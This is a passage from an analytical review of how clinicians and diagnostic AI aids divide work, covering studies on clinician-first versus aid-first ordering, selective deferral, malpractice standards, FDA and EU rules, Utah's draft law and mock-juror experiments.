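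The study is small, and fewer than half of the clinicians invited agreed to an interview. When the researchers judged what the clinician should have noticed, they already knew that every patient had cancer. They acknowledge they can't show that poor awareness caused the errors.

Another difference is that a patient's true condition may never be known. In a flight simulator, researchers can compare what a pilot believes the altitude is with the actual altitude. If the man on the ward gets antibiotics early and recovers, nobody may ever be sure whether he was developing sepsis, so it is hard to say whether the doctor understood the situation accurately or was merely cautious.

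The aviation research therefore applies best to emergencies, intensive care and procedures such as colonoscopy, where conditions change quickly and the facts soon become clear. Its advice to know an aid's inputs and limits applies more widely, because a clinician needs that information however long the diagnosis takes.

### Doubts about the concept

Some researchers think "situation awareness" explains less than it seems to. The psychologist John Flach warned in the 1990s that investigators can reason in a circle, inferring from a pilot's mistake that the pilot lost awareness and then explaining the mistake by the loss of awareness. Sidney Dekker, who studies accidents, has argued that "loss of situation awareness" often means only that investigators now know more than the person did at the time. This matters for accountability because the phrase can make a failure of equipment or organisation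 sound like a failure of the clinician's mind.

The levels can also be hard to tell apart. In *Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and critical care in 200 cases* (Schulz, Krautheim and colleagues, 2016), two experts classified reports from a German incident-reporting system. They found awareness errors in 81.5% of cases (38% in perception, 31.5% in understanding and 12% in projection). The experts initially agreed in 90% of cases on whether there was an awareness error, but in only 67% on its level.

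The 12% figure may also understate the problem of projection, because when related errors occurred at several levels, the experts counted only the most basic one. Some of the perception errors had little to do with anyone's state of mind. In one report, a doctor on the emergency team did not hear a beeper because the intensive care unit was too noisy and the phone kept ringing.

Endsley's best reply to the charge of circularity is that researchers can measure awareness before anything goes wrong. They pause a simulation, hide the displays and ask people what is happening and what will happen next, then check the answers against the simulator. In a 2021 meta-analysis, which the National Academies report cites, she found 47 studies in which awareness predicted performance. That count would be more informative alongside the number of studies that found no such link. Endsley also chaired the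 committee that wrote the report, so the report's support for the concept is not independent.

Her reply holds for experiments that measure awareness before an error occurs, but not for incident reports or interviews, in which reviewers infer the lack of awareness from the error. A hospital that investigates a missed case of sepsis should therefore ask which fact the doctor lacked and who could have provided it, rather than stop at the finding that the doctor "lost situation awareness".

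### Testing whether clinicians can take over

A simulation could test whether awareness of a patient's condition helps clinicians recover when a diagnostic aid fails. Researchers could randomly assign doctors either to examine each patient and record a working diagnosis before seeing the aid's output, or to see the output first. The aid would work well for several patients, then stop receiving new blood results for one who is getting worse, with no sign of the fault on the screen.

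The researchers would pause the simulation before the decline became obvious and ask the doctor for the facts in the table above. They would then restart it and record whether the doctor rescued the patient in time. The questions might alert doctors to the problem, so some doctors should face the failure without the pause.

A trial with about 60 doctors in each group would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference if 75% of the doctors who assessed patients first successfully took over when the aid failed, compared with 50% of the others. Each doctor should encounter only one failure, because anyone who has just seen the aid fail will be on guard for the next.

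If doctors who knew the facts before the failure were much more likely to rescue the patient, hospitals could reasonably require that knowledge before a clinician signs, and makers would have to provide the necessary information. If that knowledge made no difference, the requirement would give clinicians more work and more blame without making patients safer.

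## Ways to divide the work between clinician and aid

A clinician's ability to take over when an aid fails depends partly on what the clinician was doing before the failure. Hospitals can choose which parts of the work the clinician and the aid each do, and in what order. This choice affects accuracy, time and how much of the diagnosis the clinician can later explain.

### Shared control and supervisory control

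Engineers faced this kind of choice long before hospitals did, for example when designing steering assistance for cars. In one design, a motor pushes gently on the steering wheel when the car drifts from its lane, and the driver can follow or resist the push. Abbink, Carlson and colleagues (2018) call this shared control in *A topology of shared control systems*. They define it as a human and a robot "interacting congruently in a perception-action cycle" on a changing task that either could do alone in ideal conditions. Here, the driver and the steering system both track the road and act on the car at the same time.

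In another design, the car steers itself until it reaches the limits of what it can do, and then the driver takes the wheel. This is traded control, because only one of them steers at any moment.

A steering wheel that pushes back lets the driver feel a disagreement with the computer before the car has moved. Some other shared-steering designs lack this advantage because they blend the driver's steering with the computer's and send the result to the tyres. The driver may not notice what the computer contributed and may be unable to overrule it.

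Supervisory control is a more distant relationship. In *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control* (1984), Sheridan describes a person who interprets the situation with a computer's help and sets goals that the computer pursues automatically. A driver who tells the car to keep to its lane and watches it steer is a supervisor in this sense. Sheridan gives supervisors six jobs: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, noticing when it fails or finishes, intervening, and learning from experience.

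Neither shared control nor supervisory control strictly describes an ordinary diagnostic aid. Abbink and colleagues exclude decision support from shared control because it helps a person perceive a situation but doesn't act on it. Sheridan likewise wrote that computer aids for medical diagnosis did not meet his definition of supervisory control. Drivers who share a steering wheel with software feel resistance when they disagree with it, but a doctor who disagrees with a diagnostic aid feels none and may not even know that they disagree. Drivers also see within seconds whether a correction worked, while a doctor may wait months to find out.

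Abbink and colleagues quote a looser definition by Endsley and Kaber that is closer to diagnosis. In it, the person and the computer both generate options, and the person chooses among them.

Some of the engineers' advice also applies in hospitals. Disagreement between the clinician and the aid should be obvious before a decision takes effect, and the clinician should have time to act on it. An aid that merged a doctor's estimate with the software's into a single risk score would have the same fault as blended steering, because nobody could tell what each had contributed.

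Supervisory control better describes an autonomous system, such as retinal screening under a medical director who audits the results without seeing each patient's photographs. The director can answer for how the service runs but cannot explain an individual result. Supervisors can also gradually disengage from their work. In the short essay *Automation*, Sheridan lists "diffusion and abandonment of responsibility" among the ways automation can alienate people from their work.

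### Four stages of automation

An aid may take over one part of the diagnostic process and leave the others unchanged, so asking only whether a hospital has automated diagnosis is too crude. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divide the work that machines can do into four stages. The table applies these stages to chest pain and lists existing aids that do similar work.

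| Stage | In a patient with chest pain | An aid that does similar work |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Asking when the pain began | AMIE, which interviews patients |
| Analysing information | Estimating the chance of a closed artery | Queen of Hearts, which reads ECGs |
| Selecting a decision | Choosing between discharge and more tests | LumineticsCore, which determines who should see an eye specialist |
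| Carrying out the decision | Calling the surgical team | Doctronic, which can send a renewed prescription to a pharmacy |

Each stage can be anything from fully manual to fully automatic, and a system can be more automated at one stage than at another. Queen of Hearts analyses the ECG without help, but a doctor decides what to do about its alarm. The boundary between analysis and decision is blurry, because a yes-or-no alarm has a built-in threshold.

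Parasuraman and colleagues would choose the level of automation mainly by its effect on human performance, then by the system's reliability and the consequences of mistakes. Their model also shows why "clinician in the loop" is vague. A doctor who makes every decision may still depend on software for all the information behind those decisions, and so be unable to answer for missing information that the software didn't collect.

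### Clinician first or aid first

When the clinician goes first, they diagnose the patient, then see the aid's opinion and decide whether to revise the diagnosis. If the hospital keeps a record of the original diagnosis, the clinician can explain both it and any revision. When the aid goes first, the clinician still makes the final diagnosis but may never know what they would have thought without the aid.

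In an early comparison of the two orders, *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's output along with the X-ray, and the other eight saw it only after recording a provisional reading.

Radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start reported 71% of the findings it flagged, compared with 65% for those who read the X-ray first. The gap came mostly from findings not critical to the animal's health (76% against 65%). For critical findings, the gap was only two percentage points, perhaps because the radiologists took more care over those.

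The radiologists who read first hardly used the AI. They changed 70 of their 10,560 readings, or about 5% of those that disagreed with it. A hospital with this result would preserve its clinicians' independence but gain little from buying the aid.

Overall accuracy was 91% with the AI first and 90% with the radiologist first, and the AI alone scored 94%. These figures are less impressive than they look because only 7% of the possible findings were present, so a radiologist who reported nothing on any X-ray would have scored 93%. Separating the AI's right and wrong outputs is more informative, and the researchers did this for the findings that radiologists were least likely to dispute. When the AI was right, accuracy was 96% if radiologists saw its output immediately and 94% if they read the X-ray first. When it was wrong, the figures were 62% and 66%. Taken at face value, showing the AI first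 would be better as long as it was wrong on fewer than a third of such findings, but with so few radiologists the differences could easily be chance.

A provisional reading also took no extra time, since both groups averaged about 190 seconds per X-ray.

### The 2026 trial

Everett and colleagues compared the two orders using a language model that could discuss its reasoning. The 27 clinicians who saw the AI's analysis before answering scored 3.0 points higher than the 43 who answered first. That difference could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was too small to reliably detect a difference of less than about 10 points.

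Clinicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient. The order made no clear difference to how well they listed evidence for and against each diagnosis. The higher scores are some evidence for putting the aid first, but they come from one of several comparisons in a trial that the researchers call exploratory.

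Clinicians who answered first also took longer, averaging 688 seconds per case against 631 for those who saw the AI first, though the difference was not significant. But six clinicians, all in the group that answered first, had not followed the instructions, for example by giving the AI the case without their own answers. Excluding them raised the group's average to 723 seconds and the gap to 92 seconds, which would add about half an hour to a shift of 20 patients. If volunteers skip a step in a supervised one-hour session, busy clinicians probably will too.

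These clinicians were much more willing to change their minds than the veterinary radiologists, perhaps partly because this AI commented on the clinician's own diagnoses, whereas the radiologists saw only a probability and a flag. The clinicians also had to state whether they were keeping or revising their answers. Fourteen of those who answered first never discussed the case with the AI beyond the required input, yet all 14 changed an answer after reading its analysis.

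The most surprising result was that clinicians' answers evidently influenced the AI's own analysis, even though its instructions were to disregard them at that stage. Clinicians who went first pasted their answers into the system along with the case. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when the clinician had gone first, but in only 3% when the AI had gone first.

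When a diagnostic aid receives the doctor's diagnosis first, its agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. A doctor who suspects acid reflux may feel reassured to find it on the AI's list, although the AI may have listed it only because the doctor did. A hospital can avoid this by running the aid before giving it the doctor's diagnosis and hiding the result until the doctor has committed to a view.

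### Separate readings, with a second doctor for disagreements

When the doctor and the aid form separate opinions, someone has to settle any disagreement, and the doctor may be reluctant to abandon their own view. Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, in *Five Degrees of Separation* (2025), tested an arrangement in which that doctor never sees the aid's output. If the doctor and the aid disagree, a second doctor reads the case without talking to the first, and the majority opinion becomes the final diagnosis.

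In a comparison of arrangements across four kinds of medical work, separate readings by clinician and aid gave the best results for MRI scans (87% accuracy), X-rays (89%) and endoscopy (85%). Showing the aid's advice from the start was best only for ECGs (82%). Some of the advantage of separate readings may come from the extra doctor involved rather than from withholding the aid's advice. A fairer comparison would also give a second doctor to clinicians who see the aid's advice first.

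In the earlier example, the aid is right in 90 of 100 cases and the doctor in 80, and their mistakes are unrelated. On a yes-or-no question, they are both right in 72 cases and disagree in 26. A second doctor who is right in 80% of the disagreements settles about 21 of them correctly, which brings the total to about 93 correct cases, compared with 90 for the aid alone.

The second doctor reads only about a quarter of the cases, but those are likely to be the difficult ones, so 80% may be too optimistic. As before, the hospital would do better to follow the aid alone if the doctor who settles the disagreements is right less than about 69% of the time.

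The arrangement also makes it harder to know who should explain the diagnosis. The first doctor doesn't know about the disagreement, the second knows only their own reading, and nobody has weighed the reasons on each side. A patient who asks why the hospital chose one diagnosis over another could learn only that it received more votes. Cabitza and colleagues mention a more complex version in which the two doctors discuss the case. That would take longer, but either doctor could then answer for the result.

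### Information without a recommendation

An aid can also organise the facts and leave the diagnosis to the clinician. This appeals to people who worry about automation bias, because the clinician has no automated diagnosis to copy. The clinician controls the decision and can explain it, though whoever designed the display should be accountable for what it leaves out.

In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested this approach on urgent decisions about injured children. Thirty-five clinicians from six US health systems watched 12 simulated cases, each with a spoken report of about 90 seconds. They had until 30 seconds after the report ended to decide whether the child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. In three cases they had no AI support. In three others, a display collected the important findings as they came in. In the remaining six, the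 display also estimated the child's risk and recommended a decision once the report ended. A quarter of the recommendations were deliberately wrong.

| Comparison | Odds ratio for a correct decision | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Information against no AI | 1.26 | 0.79 to 1.98 |
| Information and recommendation against no AI | 1.80 | 1.21 to 2.70 |
| Information and recommendation against information | 1.44 | 0.96 to 2.14 |

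Clinicians without AI were right about 55% of the time. From that baseline, an odds ratio of 1.26 would raise accuracy to about 61%, and 1.80 to about 69%. Only the display with recommendations was clearly better than no AI, but it was not clearly better than information alone, so the experiment doesn't show that the recommendations caused the improvement. Neither display changed how long clinicians took.

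The timing of the answers is another reason for doubt. In about a third of the decisions that came with a recommendation, the clinician answered and moved on before it appeared. Among the final answers that clinicians chose while the report was still playing, 64% were right in cases that would later show a recommendation, compared with 55% in cases with information only. The recommendation can't explain that gap, because clinicians had not seen it yet.

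Clinicians also seldom changed their answers to match a recommendation after seeing it. They switched from a wrong answer to the right one in 15 of the 306 decisions where the recommendation was right, and switched to the wrong answer in two of the 102 where it was wrong.

The study is more convincing about the practical problem of timing. Clinicians made about half of their first choices before they had heard the examination findings. Advice from an aid that needs all the facts may therefore come too late, while earlier advice is based on less information and may fix the clinician's attention on a mistake. In an emergency, whether the clinician or the aid goes first may depend on which of them is ready.

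### Clear cases for the aid and the rest for clinicians

In selective deferral, the aid handles cases in which its confidence is high, as ChestLink does with normal chest X-rays, and passes the others to a clinician. The arrangements above all require a clinician to look at every case.

An aid's confidence alone is a poor guide to which cases it should pass to a clinician, because the clinician may find the same cases difficult. Wilder and colleagues (2020) addressed this problem with pathologists who look for breast cancer that has spread to lymph nodes. According to Everett and colleagues, Wilder's team modelled where the pathologists did badly, and trained the software to do best on those cases and to recognise when to ask for a pathologist's opinion. This makes more sense than building the most accurate aid possible and then deciding what people should do. But it depends on knowing the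 clinicians' weaknesses, which will differ between hospitals and change over time.

The Cedars-Sinai urgent care software made no recommendation in about a fifth of cases, which gives an idea of how many would remain for clinicians. Physicians still treated all the patients, so the study doesn't show what would have happened if the software alone had treated those it made recommendations for.

Letting software report normal X-rays without a radiologist reading them can save a lot of time. Suppose the software reports 600 of 1,000 chest X-rays as normal and is wrong about three of them. At three minutes per X-ray, radiologists save 30 hours. They can answer for the 400 they read, but not for the three missed cases, which no clinician saw. Whoever decided that the software was reliable enough and set its threshold is responsible for those.

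That party should also have radiologists re-read a random sample of the X-rays that the software has cleared.

Deferral also makes the radiologists' remaining cases harder on average. Radiologists who read only the difficult 400 will make more mistakes per X-ray than before, even if their skill has not changed. A hospital that compared their new error rate with their old one could wrongly conclude that they had become careless.

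### An interview by the aid and a later review

An aid can also take the patient's history and leave a clinician to review it. The clinician still makes the decision but doesn't choose the questions that led to it. If the software fails to ask a man with chest pain about sildenafil, the transcript will look complete, and reviewers will notice the gap only if they think of the question themselves.

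How much the clinician can answer for depends on when the review takes place and whether the clinician meets the patient. In the Boston trial of AMIE, clinicians received the transcript before an appointment and could repeat any question. A clinician who approves a plan from the transcript alone can answer for having read it carefully, but not for missing a symptom that only an examination would reveal. A review after treatment, as in the later stages of Utah's acne pilot, can't prevent the original mistake, but it can improve the system and may allow someone to contact the patient.

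The best evidence for this arrangement again comes from Cedars-Sinai, where expert reviewers preferred the software's recommendations to the treating physicians' decisions. But experts who judge a visit from its records, like any other reviewer, can't see the answer to a question that nobody asked. Following the patients afterwards would reveal more of these omissions.

It is also unclear how much time a later review saves. If an interview takes a clinician ten minutes and reading a transcript takes three, the review appears to save seven minutes. But if the clinician also has to call one patient in five for a full interview, the average time per patient rises to five minutes, which reduces the saving to five. A hospital that expects reviewers to finish in 30 seconds would save more time, but the reviewers would have little basis for answering for the diagnosis.

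### Accuracy, time and independence

The table summarizes the evidence on each arrangement. Its accuracy figures come from different tasks and scoring methods, so they can't be used to rank the arrangements.

| Arrangement | Accuracy | Clinicians' time | Independence of the clinician's judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician first | 82% (Everett and colleagues); 90% (Fogliato and colleagues) | 688 seconds; about 190 seconds | High, with a first opinion on record |
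| Aid first | 85% and 91% in the same studies | 631 seconds; about 190 seconds | Low, since the aid's view comes before the clinician's |
| Separate readings | 85% to 89% in three of four kinds of work (Cabitza and colleagues) | One reading, plus a second doctor for disagreements | Very high, but nobody weighs both opinions |
| Information only | No clear gain over no AI (Mastrianni and colleagues) | No clear change | Fairly high, though the aid selects the facts |
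| Aid handles clear cases | Depends on mistakes in cases nobody reads | Probably the largest saving | Full for cases passed on, none for the rest |
| Aid interviews, clinician reviews | 77.1% of recommendations optimal, against 67.1% for physicians (Cedars-Sinai) | Saves the interview but adds a review | Limited by the questions the aid asked |

No arrangement is best on all three counts. Asking the clinician to go first makes most sense when the clinician has information the aid lacks, as a doctor at the bedside does. It is harder to justify when both look at the same image and the aid reads it better. Selective deferral suits problems where mistakes are soon discovered or do little harm. It may also be the only way to give every patient a prompt result in a department short of doctors.

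The clinician's share of the blame should depend on how the work is divided. A hospital that has the aid assess patients before the clinician does, to save a minute per patient, has chosen less independent checking. It should not expect its doctors to answer for missed errors as if they had diagnosed each patient from scratch.

### Comparing arrangements in live practice

Most of this evidence comes from written or simulated cases. Wilson, Natali and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions of Human-Machine Combination*, found comparatively few prospective studies of clinicians using decision aids in real clinical settings. Samu, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *AI as Teammate or Tool?*, reviewed 24 recent works on decision support and found that most studies of interfaces covered a single session, so they can't show how people's reliance on an aid changes over time.

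Researchers could adapt the chest-pain trial proposed earlier, which would hide the aid's output from some doctors. Instead, they could randomly assign each shift to have either the doctor or the aid go first, and continue for a year. To show which arrangement is better, and what doctors can answer for under each, they would need to measure several things:

- **Harm:** missed diagnoses and unnecessary tests, followed up and weighed as in the earlier trial.
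- **Time:** all the clinical time each patient used, including second opinions, return visits and the work of correcting mistakes.
- **Order:** when the aid's output appeared and when the doctor reached a decision, since the arrangement on paper may not be the one people follow.
- **Information:** what the doctor knew that the aid did not, and the reverse. Wilson and colleagues include the overlap in information among the eight dimensions they use to describe how people and machines combine.
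- **Explanation:** whether doctors can give the reasons for a random sample of their diagnoses a day later, without looking at the aid's output.

The trial should also include patients unlike those the maker tested the aid on. Abbink and colleagues admit that researchers, including themselves, have often tested shared control only in the conditions they designed it for, which hides its limits. An arrangement that works well for typical chest pain may fail for a patient whose heart attack feels like indigestion.

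If harmful mistakes affected 5% of patients under one arrangement and 4% under the other, the trial would need about 6,700 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Because patients on the same shift share staff, each group might need 10,000 or more. The same doctors would also work under both arrangements, so their habits might carry over and make the two look more alike than they are.

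If shifts on which doctors made a diagnosis before seeing the aid's had fewer harmful mistakes, or about the same number but much better explanations, the extra minute or so per patient would be justified. If shifts on which doctors saw the aid's diagnosis first were clearly safer, hospitals should show it first and stop treating the doctor's approval as an independent second opinion.

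## What the law asks of clinicians and how it changes their decisions

Doctors know that the order in which they and an aid assess a case can affect how a jury judges a mistake. If the threat of a lawsuit makes them check an aid's output more carefully, liability protects patients. But doctors could also protect themselves by agreeing with the aid whatever they think, or by ordering a test whenever they disagree with it.

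### The standard of care

In a malpractice case, diagnostic aids complicate the question of breach, which is whether the doctor fell short of the standard of care. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) write in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* that courts used to tie this standard closely to doctors' customary practice, but now tend to ask what a competent physician would have done in the circumstances, with the knowledge and resources available. In the United States, each side hires medical experts, and a lay jury commonly decides which account to believe. German courts routinely appoint an independent expert, whose opinion often settles the matter.

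An aid's output is arguably part of the available knowledge, so a doctor who ignores it needs a reason. But competent doctors discount information they have grounds to doubt. Courts have said little about when doctors should rely on an aid and when they should discount it, and legislatures are addressing the issue unevenly. Tanner (2026), in *States split on regulating AI in medicine*, reports that 22 states had enacted 33 laws on AI in health care by the end of July 2026, while Congress had passed no comprehensive framework.

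### When the FDA reviews an aid

Federal law also affects which aids reach a doctor without any government review. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision-support software is not a medical device, and so falls outside the FDA's control, if it meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse a medical image or a signal such as an ECG.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or published guidelines.
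- It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they need not rely primarily on them.

Queen of Hearts reads ECGs, so it is a device no matter how well it explains its alarms. A program that suggests diagnoses from a doctor's notes might be exempt if it shows the findings behind each suggestion.

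The last condition requires only that the software make it possible for doctors to review the basis for its recommendations. Nobody has to show that they do, and trials of automation bias give reason to doubt that doctors reliably catch mistakes when they can. The exemption also does not directly affect who pays for an error. A doctor who relies on an exempt program still has to meet the standard of care, with less outside evidence of how well the program works.

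### The Alabama case

Joshua Sampson was 29 when he went to Isaac Health, a clinic in Albertville, Alabama, in August 2015. His father had died of a congenital heart defect, and the family wanted to know whether they had inherited it. The clinic used a screening programme licensed from HeartWise. Clinic staff ran up to 31 tests and sent the measurements to HeartWise in Texas, where employees typed them into software that labelled each result normal or abnormal.

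The software rated the ultrasound measurements of Sampson's heart as normal. HeartWise apparently never received the images themselves, and one of the clinic's doctors testified that nobody interpreted them before Sampson died. His mother testified that a nurse practitioner told him he had a clean bill of health. He collapsed less than three weeks later and died of an abnormal heart rhythm caused by hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, an inherited thickening of the heart muscle.

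His widow sued the clinic, its two doctors and HeartWise. Bettelheim says the developer escaped liability because its licence left medical decisions to doctors. The Alabama Supreme Court's May 2023 opinion, available on Justia as *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al*, is more complicated than Bettelheim's explanation.

The licence mattered because it gave the clinic "final decision-making authority with respect to patient care", and the court held that interpreting scans, diagnosing and referring patients were therefore the doctors' job. But the court also said HeartWise could have been responsible if it had entered the measurements wrongly or used inaccurate protocols in its software. The widow had not alleged either mistake and had no evidence of them, and she had not alleged that HeartWise designed the programme negligently. Her own cardiology expert blamed the clinic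 for putting a 29-year-old through a programme built for people in their fifties.

The court added that her allegations concerned medical care and so fell under a state malpractice statute, which she had conceded did not cover HeartWise.

The developer, HeartWise, won on negligence, but the court revived the fraud claim against it because there was enough evidence that Sampson had relied on the company's website. HeartWise had promoted its programme as a way to detect disease but told the court that it was only a screening tool. The negligence claim against the clinic and doctors also survived, because they had never asked the lower court to dismiss it.

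The case is therefore weak authority for the idea that a licence can protect a developer whose software is faulty. It is better evidence that a division of labour can leave a gap, since the company had the numbers without the images and the doctors, who had the images, relied on a report about the numbers. It also shows why patients need early access to a developer's records, because a family can hardly allege that a protocol was inaccurate without seeing it.

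### Europe's rules on oversight and defective products

European makers will find it harder to use a licence to avoid liability. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured patient must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm through that defect, but need not prove that the maker was careless. A court can presume a defect if the maker refuses to disclose relevant evidence, or if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and a defect is likely.

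The directive also prevents the maker from using a contract to exclude its liability to the patient, and that liability does not shrink because someone else, such as a doctor, contributed to the harm. Suppose ECG software misses a woman's closed artery because its maker trained it mostly on men, and her doctor should have noticed her symptoms anyway. She could recover all her damages from the maker, which could then seek a contribution from the doctor or hospital under national law. The directive leaves negligence claims against the doctor to each country.

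The EU's AI Act instead tries to prevent harm. Article 14 requires makers of high-risk systems, which include most AI sold as a medical device, to design them for effective human oversight. The person overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. Article 26 requires the hospital to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

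These duties do not yet apply to AI in medical devices. The Act as passed in 2024 set them to begin on 2 August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed allowing a delay until 2 August 2028.

Giorgetti and colleagues note that Article 14 of the AI Act gives little detail on how to carry out oversight in practice. They add that the Act does not regulate liability directly but can still shift it, because whoever has the job of supervising the software is an obvious person to blame when it fails. Perhaps few of those affected know the rules. *Clinical AI Liability Literacy, Disclosure Confidence, and Adoption Readiness*, a 2026 survey of 109 professionals at one Romanian centre, found that only 24.8% were familiar with the AI Act, compared with 67.9% for Europe's data protection law.

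### Utah's draft law

Utah has drafted a law that tries to define what European law leaves vague. The state's AI policy office prepared the draft with Representative Dave Shallenberger and published it on 24 November 2026 for legislators to consider in 2027. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) sets out the draft's terms. The draft has no bill number yet, and the office is asking for comments.

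It sorts clinical AI into three classes, according to what the system does before a clinician decides.

| Class | What the system does | A likely example |
|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Drafts notes or suggests a diagnosis, but takes no clinical action until a licensed provider decides | A list of possible diagnoses that only the doctor sees |
| Directive | Carries out a clinical action before a provider reviews it, under an approved written protocol | Software that orders a troponin test for anyone with chest pain |
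| Integrated autonomous | Diagnoses, treats or prescribes without meaningful review | Retinal screening that no eye doctor reads |

The third class depends on the meaning of "meaningful review". Under the draft, a licensed provider must evaluate the particular output for the particular patient before it reaches that patient, and must have the authority to change or reject it. Five things do not count:

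- checking only a sample of outputs
- looking at the output once the patient already has it
- confirming merely that the software ran or the paperwork is in order
- letting the output go ahead unless a clinician stops it
- review by a clinician with too many cases, too little time or not enough information to judge the output properly

By this test, the later stages of Utah's own acne pilot involve no meaningful review. The Boston trial of AMIE would probably fail too, because patients saw possible diagnoses before their clinician did. A physician watched every chat and could have intervened, but the output reached patients unless the physician stopped it.

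Douer and Meyer's model gives a reason to question the fourth exclusion, since a person with time to veto an output can contribute as much information as one who must approve it. The draft's approach is still a sensible precaution, because a system that acts unless vetoed will go ahead if the clinician is called away, while one that needs approval will do nothing.

The fifth exclusion is the most ambitious. It would stop a hospital from calling a doctor the safeguard while giving that doctor thirty seconds per case. It will also be the hardest to enforce, because what counts as too little time differs between a normal chest X-ray and a patient with five illnesses.

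Directive and autonomous systems could operate in Utah only under an agreement with the state. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says the office can already make such agreements, which adjust how a rule applies to one AI product for a limited, supervised period. The new language would prevent any agreement from waiving malpractice liability.

### Who would pay in Utah

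For systems that act before a clinician's review, the draft would treat whoever controls the system as a health care provider, whom a patient can sue for malpractice. That includes the developer and anyone who can in practice configure, constrain or disable the system. The patient could recover the full amount from any one of them. HeartWise benefited in Alabama from not being a health care provider, but under the draft, the developer of an autonomous system in Utah could not use that defence. Nonalgorithmic observes that a hospital that configures the software might also count as a controller.

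Clinicians would not breach the standard of care merely by using AI or by declining to use it. A clinician who acts on a wrong output would be presumed to have met the standard if the system showed nothing that could reasonably have revealed the error. The patient could rebut this presumption by proving that a reasonable provider would have caught the error. The hospital and the developer would get no such presumption. Hospitals also could not make using a particular tool a condition of employment, which partly matches the American Medical Association's position on compulsory use.

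The presumption is fair to a doctor who could not have known that a blood result was missing, but it protects only doctors who act on the aid's output. A doctor who overrides a correct warning would have to defend that decision under the ordinary standard, so following the aid would be legally safer in a doubtful case.

It could also give clinicians a reason to prefer uninformative software. A doctor whose screen marks a missing breathing rate in red may lose the presumption because the error is detectable, while a doctor who sees only a score probably keeps it. Legislators could reduce this problem by requiring the software to display a minimum of information and holding the developer responsible for what is left out.

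Utah's draft would require a hospital to record, for every AI tool, the version it runs, its class, the patients it is used on, who may act on its output, when a clinician must review that output, who is told about failures, and who answers legal claims. Hospitals would also have to find out how a predictive tool was built and how it performs before using it. By contrast, under federal policy, certified health record systems will no longer have to disclose that information from 28 December 2026.

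### What mock jurors punish

Regardless of statute, an American jury may have to decide whether a doctor who disagreed with an aid acted reasonably. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues tested how people make that judgment in a 2025 *NEJM AI* study. In the study, which Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes, more than 1,300 members of the public considered a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed either bleeding in a stroke patient's brain or an abnormality in the chest of a patient who later died. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions of the case, one of which did not mention AI.

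The brain case had 652 participants. The table shows three of its versions, using figures from Nonalgorithmic.

| What participants learned about the AI | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI in the case | 56.3% |
| The AI flagged the bleed | 72.9% |
| The AI flagged the bleed, but half of its flags are false alarms | 48.8% |

The radiologist made the same mistake each time. If the five groups were of equal size, the rise from 56.3% to 72.9% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 28 percentage points. In the chest case, 78.7% of participants sided with the patient when the AI had flagged the cancer. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that in both cases participants sided with the patient less often when the AI had agreed with the radiologist.

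It can be fair for jurors to hold an AI's flag against a radiologist who missed a bleed, because the warning gave the radiologist a better chance of finding it than one working alone would have had. The flag would be unfair evidence if jurors assumed that the AI is nearly always right, so the AI's error rate matters.

But jurors may have given the error rate too much weight. An alarm that is right half the time is a strong reason to look again, because far fewer than half of all brain scans show a bleed. A doctor who dismisses such an alarm needs a good explanation. Yet participants who heard the error rate were slightly less likely to side with the patient than those who heard of no AI, though that difference could be due to chance. Perhaps they took "half are false alarms" to mean that the alarm was no better than a coin toss. A lawyer who wants to inform a jury should also say how common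 the condition is among patients whose scans raise no alarm.

In every version the radiologist had missed a disease, whether or not the AI flagged it. No participant judged a doctor who followed a false alarm and ordered a scan that did harm. The participants also answered alone, without hearing witnesses or deliberating with a jury, and most real malpractice claims never reach a jury. The results are good evidence of how a flag changes people's first reaction, but they can't be used to estimate the odds of losing a lawsuit. Those reactions may also change quickly. In Penn State Health News' *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026), Bernstein says that people's perceptions of AI, and what they mean for human liability, are changing along with the technology.

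### Reading the scan first

The order of work can affect jurors' views as much as the AI's error rate does. Bernstein's team used the brain bleed case again in *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* (*Nature Health*, March 2026). All 282 participants learned that the AI had correctly flagged the scan, the radiologist had seen no bleeding, and the patient then received a clot-dissolving drug and suffered permanent brain damage.

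In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist read the scan first without the AI and then again with it. Participants sided with the patient in 74.7% of cases after a single reading and 52.9% after two, a difference of about 22 percentage points (roughly 11 to 33).

The patient's injury was equally severe in both versions, so participants were evidently judging how the radiologist had worked. It is reasonable to give credit for that. But the second version added both an extra reading and an independent first opinion, and the experiment can't separate their effects. AJMC (2026) also notes that nobody knows whether two readings would protect a radiologist when the AI misses the abnormality.

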